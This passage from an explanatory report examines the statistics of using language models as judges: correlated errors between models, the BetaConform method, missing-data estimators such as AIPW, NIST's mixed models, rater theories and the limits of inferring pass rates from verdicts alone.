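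Adding more judges with the same blind spot would not expose the error, because their verdicts would look exactly like those of independent judges who are 95% accurate. The calculation has measured how well the judges detect what looks good to a judge. Only outside information about which answers are actually good can distinguish judges who share a blind spot from independent, accurate ones.

### How often models make the same mistakes

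Language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a public collection of test results. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

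Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A panel of the best models from several companies may therefore provide less independent evidence than it seems to.

Some of this agreement would arise even between models with nothing in common, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The cause doesn't matter for the calculation above, since any tendency to make the same mistakes violates independence. But the 60% figure doesn't show how far off the estimates would be for pass-or-fail verdicts. Two wrong judges always agree on such a verdict, so the size of the error depends on how often they are wrong on the same answers.

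Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their deviations from the human rating was about 0.65. This probably overstates the correlation between the models' own errors, because a mistake in the human rating shifts both deviations in the same direction.

Shared mistakes also distort judges' scores. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, that model marked other models' answers correct whenever they shared its mistakes. It therefore overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company. BetaConform, which the next section discusses, models how a panel's votes cluster instead of treating them as independent.

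### Tasks that a computer can check

The problem is much easier when a computer can supply the label, for example by running a program's tests, comparing a numerical answer with a known solution or checking a formal proof. These labels are cheap, so a company can collect thousands for each new model instead of reusing old ones. They don't depend on which people the company hired, and they can cover work that few experts could assess. With enough of them, the company may not need an AI judge.

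A computer's check can still miss part of what the company wants to know. A program may pass all its tests and still contain a bug that none of them covers. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but people have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind. A final answer can match the answer key even when the reasoning behind it is faulty.

A company might also measure a judge's error rates on checkable tasks, such as maths problems, and apply them to tasks that nobody can check, such as open-ended medical advice. As with reusing old labels, the error rates may not carry over, but here the company can't collect fresh labels to find out.

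## Why has no single framework covered every use of a judge?

Single verdicts, abstention, average scores, comparisons, certificates and the judge's own accuracy have each needed their own mathematics. Qu, Choi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* that the field still needed a unified, theoretically grounded framework for assessing language models across applications. They said this in one sentence of a literature review and didn't specify what the framework should cover. Several theories unify parts of the problem, but none covers all six, and there are mathematical reasons to doubt that any could without assumptions that someone has to check for each use.

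### What BetaConform estimates

Qu and colleagues' own method, BetaConform, is much narrower in scope. It uses a few dozen labelled items to estimate how often the majority verdict of a panel of judges is wrong. The panels had up to 11 members, which were apparently repeated runs of the same model.

On the benchmarks HaluEval and JudgeBench, the number of correct votes per item from a panel of 11 judges clustered near zero and near 11, and adding judges hardly changed the majority's error rate. The usual approach treats the votes as independent. If they were, and each judge were right 70% of the time, the majority of 11 would be wrong only about 8% of the time, and a larger panel would be wrong less often.

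Suppose each judge on a panel is right 95% of the time on 70% of the items, but only 10% of the time on the other 30%, the hard items. A single judge is then right about 70% of the time. The panel's error rate stays at about 30% however many judges vote, because the majority is wrong on nearly all the hard items.

BetaConform therefore assumes two groups of items:

number of correct votes ~ w × BB(k, α₁, β₁) + (1 − w) × BB(k, α₂, β₂)

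Here k is the number of judges and w is the share of items in the first group. BB is the beta-binomial distribution, in which each item's chance of receiving a correct vote is drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The fitting algorithm alternates between estimating which group each labelled item belongs to and updating the two distributions.

The table shows the average error in the estimated error rate over 11 datasets, in percentage points. The last column, which isn't from the paper, gives the largest average error to expect from counting how often the majority was wrong on the same number of randomly chosen labelled items.

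| Judge | Labels used | Independent votes | BetaConform | Simple count, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 12.8 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 52 | 13.1 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| InternLM 2.5 20B | 53 | 15.0 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43 | 9.8 | 7.4 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4 | 46 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 5.9 |

BetaConform clearly improves on the assumption of independent votes, but the simple count should beat both. Qu and colleagues dismiss counting as vulnerable to sampling bias, although their own estimates come from the same kind of sample. BetaConform may fall short partly because its published update rule sets α + β equal to the total number of votes in a group. With 50 items and 11 judges, the totals for the two groups add up to 550. Values that large leave almost no variation between items in the same group, and the beta distribution was chosen to model that variation.

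BetaConform also has a rule for when to stop labelling. After each new label, it calculates how far each item's number of correct votes is from the average, and takes a high quantile of these distances, as in conformal prediction. Labelling stops when a new label moves the quantile by less than a set threshold. But the quantile can still be wrong at that point, because after 50 labels one more seldom changes it much.

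The paper's theorem nevertheless claims that, with a threshold of 0.03, the estimate is within 3% of the error rate implied by the two-group model. If that model were correct and the true error rate were 30%, the estimate would be off by less than one point, whereas the reported errors average 6 to 9 points. The proof moves from a small last step to a small total error without justifying it. (There is also some confusion about the threshold. Qu and colleagues give 0.01 for the main experiments, but their formula would then require about 117 labels, and the numbers they used fit 0.03.)

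With only ten labels, BetaConform averages its fitted parameters with those from other datasets, giving more weight to datasets with similar text. The 3.4-point error highlighted in the abstract, for Llama on TruthfulQA, is the lowest among 55 combinations of judge and dataset. Averaging reduced the error in 38 of the 55 and increased it in 17. The worst case was GPT-3.5 on HalluDial, where the error rose from 16.6 to 23.8 points. A judge can make different mistakes on datasets with similar text, so this step has the same weakness as reusing an old calibration set, and the paper offers no guarantee for it.

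None of BetaConform's three parts, then, has a sound guarantee for the error rate it estimates. Even a perfect estimate of a panel's accuracy wouldn't let the company correct a pass rate, because that requires separate values for sensitivity and specificity. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses a related model that estimates the two separately from one judge's repeated verdicts, assuming only that J is above zero. The smallest judge it tested accepted 78.6% of bad answers and had a J of about 0.09. Majority voting with such a judge would accept most bad answers, but the model still applies because J is above zero. However, the model has to infer the truth from the pattern of votes, so it can't distinguish a mistake the judge repeats in every run from a correct verdict.

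### Treating unread answers as missing data

The most successful unification so far concerns average scores. It treats every answer as having a human label, but most of the labels are missing because no doctor has read those answers. Chen and colleagues use this view to show that several estimators differ only in how they predict a missing label. Plain PPI uses the judge's verdict as the prediction, PPI++ multiplies the verdict by a number, and RePPI uses a flexible model to learn the relationship between the verdict and the label.

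A more general formula also lets the company choose which answers the doctors are more likely to read:

contribution of a labelled answer = prediction + (label − prediction) / chance that the doctors label it

An unlabelled answer contributes its prediction, and the estimate is the average of all contributions. Statisticians call this *augmented inverse-probability weighting* (AIPW). Suppose the company predicts that 25% of rejected answers are good, and the doctors read a random fifth of them. An unread answer contributes 0.25, a good answer they read contributes 0.25 + 0.75/0.2 = 4, and a bad answer they read contributes 0.25 − 0.25/0.2 = −1. If 40% of rejected answers are good, the expected average is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × (0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1) = 0.40, so the estimate is right on average despite the wrong prediction.

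*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) applies this to agents, which complete tasks through a series of actions. In its simulation, the records of four agents led the judge to make different kinds of mistakes. Even with the judge's exact average error rates from the calibration data, a Rogan-Gladen correction was off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 runs. AIPW with a random sample of human labels for each agent had a bias below 0.3 points, and its 95% intervals contained the true value about 94–95% of the time.

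Estimating the judge's error rates separately for each kind of task did not fix the first method in a test by Ameur and colleagues, who divided tasks into 48 kinds by length, subject and use of tools. With 600 old labels, only 21% of the new tasks were of a kind with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. The average error was 18.8 points, and it was still 7.7 points with 4,800 labels. Labelling a random 12% of the new tasks reduced it to about 2 points.

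The theory extends to differences between models, which are also averages, and to large-sample certificates. A company could estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity in the same way, as ratios of averages. But the theory requires that every answer have a known, non-zero chance of receiving a label, so it can't justify using labels from another chatbot. It also doesn't cover single verdicts or abstention, since knowing that 87.5% of passed answers are good doesn't show which ones are bad.

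### Treating questions as a sample

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to unification, starting with the questions. It distinguishes two targets that evaluators often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, while *generalized accuracy* is its accuracy on all the similar questions the benchmark might have included.

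Suppose a model always answers 50 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly and always fails the other 50. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, with no uncertainty. But another 100 questions from the same source could easily give 45% or 55%, so its generalized accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points. Similarly, if 10,000 chatbot answers respond to only 100 different questions, no number of human labels on those answers can show precisely how the chatbot would do on other questions.

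Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with *generalized linear mixed models*. In its simplest form, such a model is:

log-odds of a correct answer = model's ability − question's difficulty

Mixed models treat the difficulties of questions as random draws from a population, typically one that follows a bell curve. In tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, mixed models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages did. They can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's announcement of the publication, *New Report*, gives the example of two tasks on which a set of language models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the language models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On logical fallacies, the questions differed less, but the language models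 were less consistent on each one.

The extra precision depends on the assumed distribution of difficulties, which evaluators can partly check. The bigger limitation for this report is that the published model has no term for a judge's mistakes, because the three benchmarks have answer keys. Adding one would again require estimating those mistakes from human labels. The model also doesn't cover single verdicts, abstention or the judge's own accuracy.

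### Treating judges as raters

Educational testers have long dealt with raters who disagree. *Generalizability theory* divides the variation in scores into parts due to the people tested, the tasks, the raters and the interactions between them. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies this theory to essays and treats human and AI raters as separate types.

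For the chatbot, suppose differences between answers account for a variance of 0.5 in the ratings, and the choice of judge and other noise account for 0.4. The share due to the answers is then 0.5/0.9 = 56% with one judge, and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 83% with the average of four. This helps in deciding how many judges to use. But if all four judges favour long answers, under the theory that preference counts as a real difference between answers, so the 83% could mostly reflect length.

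*Item response theory* goes further and models each rating. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses this formula:

P(rating of k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the answer's quality, α is how sharply the judge distinguishes between answers, and βₖ is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of k or higher. The judge has separate α and β values for each wording of its instructions, so a wording that makes it stricter raises the β values without lowering the estimated quality. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) explains that a related model, the many-facet Rasch model, can include each rater's severity.

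Both theories define quality by what the ratings have in common, so neither can detect leniency shared by every wording and every judge. Zhu also criticises the item-response paper for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. That reliability is the variance in quality divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the estimation error. With an error variance of 0.25, reliability would be 0.80 for answers with a quality variance of 1, but 0.67 for answers with a quality variance of 0.5. The same judge would pass on the first set and fail on the second only because the answers in the second set vary less in quality.

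| Framework | What it brings together | Main assumptions | Targets it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaConform | Clustered votes, a stopping rule and other datasets | Two groups of items; similar text means similar judge errors | All except the judge's own accuracy |
| Missing-data theory | PPI, PPI++, maximum likelihood and unequal sampling | Every answer has a known chance of receiving a label | Single verdicts and abstention |
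| NIST's mixed models | Accuracy on a benchmark and on similar questions | Correct grades; a distribution for question difficulty | Single verdicts, abstention and the judge's own accuracy |
| Generalizability theory | Variation from answers, tasks and raters | The raters have no shared bias | All six, unless people are among the raters |
| Item response theory | Answer quality, strictness and wording | One scale of quality; no shared bias | All six, unless human labels anchor the scale |

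### Why one guarantee can't replace another

A framework could cover all six targets with one method if a guarantee about one target implied the others, but only a few such implications hold. If a 95% interval for the chatbot's failure rate lies entirely below 10%, the company can use it as a certificate. A certificate can't replace the interval, because two chatbots certified at below 10% might have failure rates of 1% and 9%, and the certificates don't show which is better.

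An accurate average and accurate single verdicts are even less closely related. Even if the company knows that exactly 70% of its chatbot's answers are good, its judge could be identifying every bad answer or flipping a coin. A judge that is right on 90% of answers can still misestimate the pass rate by 10 points.

A framework might instead estimate the probability of each human label for every combination of question, answer and verdict, from which all six guarantees would follow. But the impossibility theorem for conditional coverage rules out useful guarantees of this kind without assumptions about how answers resemble each other, and a framework that depends on such assumptions is no longer general.

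The targets also differ in how many labels they need and which answers those labels should cover. With the example judge, estimating a pass rate near 70% to within 5 points takes about 202 random labels. Estimating the judge's specificity to the same precision takes labels on about 323 bad answers, which means labeling nearly 1,080 random answers. An abstention rule needs labels for verdicts near the confidence threshold. One calibration set used for every purpose will often be too small for one and larger than necessary for another.

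### What verdicts alone can't show

More fundamentally, no framework can extend a judge's results to new data without some knowledge of the judge's errors on that data. Suppose the judge passes 72% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. A judge that passes 72% of good answers and 72% of bad ones would produce this result whatever share of the answers was good, so the pass rate alone is consistent with any share from 0% to 100%.

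Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, turn this into a theorem about confidence intervals. An uninformative judge's verdicts would look the same whether all the answers were good or all were bad. A valid 95% interval for the share of good answers must therefore include 100% in at least 95% of samples and 0% in at least 95% of samples. This means it must include both, and everything between them, at least 90% of the time, whatever the sample size.

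Assuming that the judge passes good answers *at least* as often as bad ones doesn't help either, because the two rates could still be equal. Nor does adding judges, if we assume nothing about how their errors are related. The theorem doesn't rule out the three-judge calculation in the previous section only because that calculation assumes the judges' errors are independent.

Limits on the judge's errors help. Suppose the company is sure that, on the new data, the example judge's sensitivity and specificity are within 5 points of their usual values. The table shows the true pass rate that a raw rate of 72% would then imply.

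| Sensitivity | Specificity | True pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 62% |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 67% |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 70% |
| 0.85 | 0.65 | 74% |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 78% |

The true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 78%, and a million more verdicts wouldn't narrow this range. About 116 human labels from the new data, without any judge, would give a 95% interval of the same width. If the company knows only that sensitivity is at least a and specificity at least b, the range is wider:

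(raw pass rate + b − 1) / b ≤ true pass rate ≤ raw pass rate / a

With a = 0.85 and b = 0.65, the true rate lies between 57% and 85%. A company that has such limits for several judges should record which judge gave which verdict instead of just counting votes. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer found that this roughly halved the width of the range in an example where three models labelled toxic text.

Five points may be optimistic. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84–88% of successes in the shortest third of task records, but only 18–48% in the longest third. They caution that length itself may not be the cause. Even so, a company that calibrated a judge on short records would greatly overestimate how many successes it recognises in long ones.

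When old labels don't cover some kinds of task at all, an estimate of the success rate that makes no assumptions about those tasks can only be a range. In one simulation, 20% of the new tasks were of an uncovered kind. Counting all of those as failures gave a success rate of 44.5%, and counting them all as successes gave 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Extrapolating from short tasks gave 43.1%, which is below that range.

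Fresh human labels solve the transfer problem, but a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at most double the effective number of labels. The labels also depend on how the company handles disagreement between doctors.

### Can a shared protocol do what a theorem can't?

Perhaps evaluators don't need one theorem if they all state their target and assumptions and report the checks that could show those assumptions to be wrong. NIST takes roughly this view. It says there is "no one-size-fits-all formula" for quantifying AI performance and asks evaluators to adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. Zhu offers a small version of this approach for judges in a table that matches each question an evaluator might ask to the quantity that answers it. Questions about the judge itself all require either correct labels or varied instructions.

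Counting a judge's errors separately for each line of its checklists can show developers which lines to rewrite. When Zhu did this, 5 of the 130 lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. A single reliability figure would not have revealed those five lines.

NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, is a broader protocol with three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Researchers at Princeton University argue in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that it focuses too much on accuracy. An agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks has the same accuracy as one that fails a different 30% each time, but a company can work around only the consistent failures. The researchers want evaluators to run each task several times and also report robustness, the agent's ability to predict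 its own failures, and the severity of those failures. This dispute is about what evaluators should measure, and asking them to state their target doesn't settle which one they should choose.

Ameur and colleagues probably offer the most complete protocol for judges. The evaluator first defines the population of tasks and has people label a small random sample. If those labels or older ones justify a single estimate, the evaluator reports it with an interval, and otherwise reports a range. A second round of labelling concentrates on the tasks with the most uncertain outcomes. The final report gives each agent a set of possible ranks instead of a single rank.

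Simulations show that statistical guarantees can fail when a method ignores repeated checks or related tasks. When evaluators checked ordinary 95% intervals after each of 3,000 tasks, the intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs. A sequential method achieved 99.5%, but its intervals were wider. In another simulation, eight equally good systems attempted ten tasks from each of 40 software projects. Treating tasks from the same project as independent led to at least one false difference between systems in 18.8% of runs. Grouping tasks by project reduced this to 3.5%.

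This is good evidence that the steps work when their assumptions hold, but the main tests are simulations. Ameur and colleagues have not yet tried the protocol on real agents with live judges. Most of the protocol's strength comes from the random human labels. It covers only averages, comparisons and rankings, so a company that needs to trust or reject individual verdicts would also need a conformal or abstention method.

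A fairer test is whether a protocol would have prevented the mistakes described in earlier sections. It would have helped with several:

- In Fiedler's biology comparison, a report of the judge's sensitivity for each model would have exposed the false assumption behind the 33-point lead for the worse model.
- SCOPE's authors would have had to say whether their 10% limit applied on average or to most calibration sets, and a reader could then have asked for a success rate.
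- For BetaConform, a required comparison with a simple count would have shown how little the model adds.

However, the checks a protocol requires can miss errors. In Fiedler's engineering comparison, the recommended check on J found no clear difference between the models, yet the corrected lead was wrong by about 20 points. A transport test with 100 labels often misses biases smaller than 10 points. If the doctors miss the same problems as the judge, all the checks can pass even though the judge is wrong.

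Two companies can also follow the same protocol and get different results. With the old, half-good calibration set from the earlier example, one could report a pass rate of 70% using Rogan-Gladen and the other 57% using PPI++. Even though both stated their assumptions honestly, a reader would need new labels from the target data to find out which is right.
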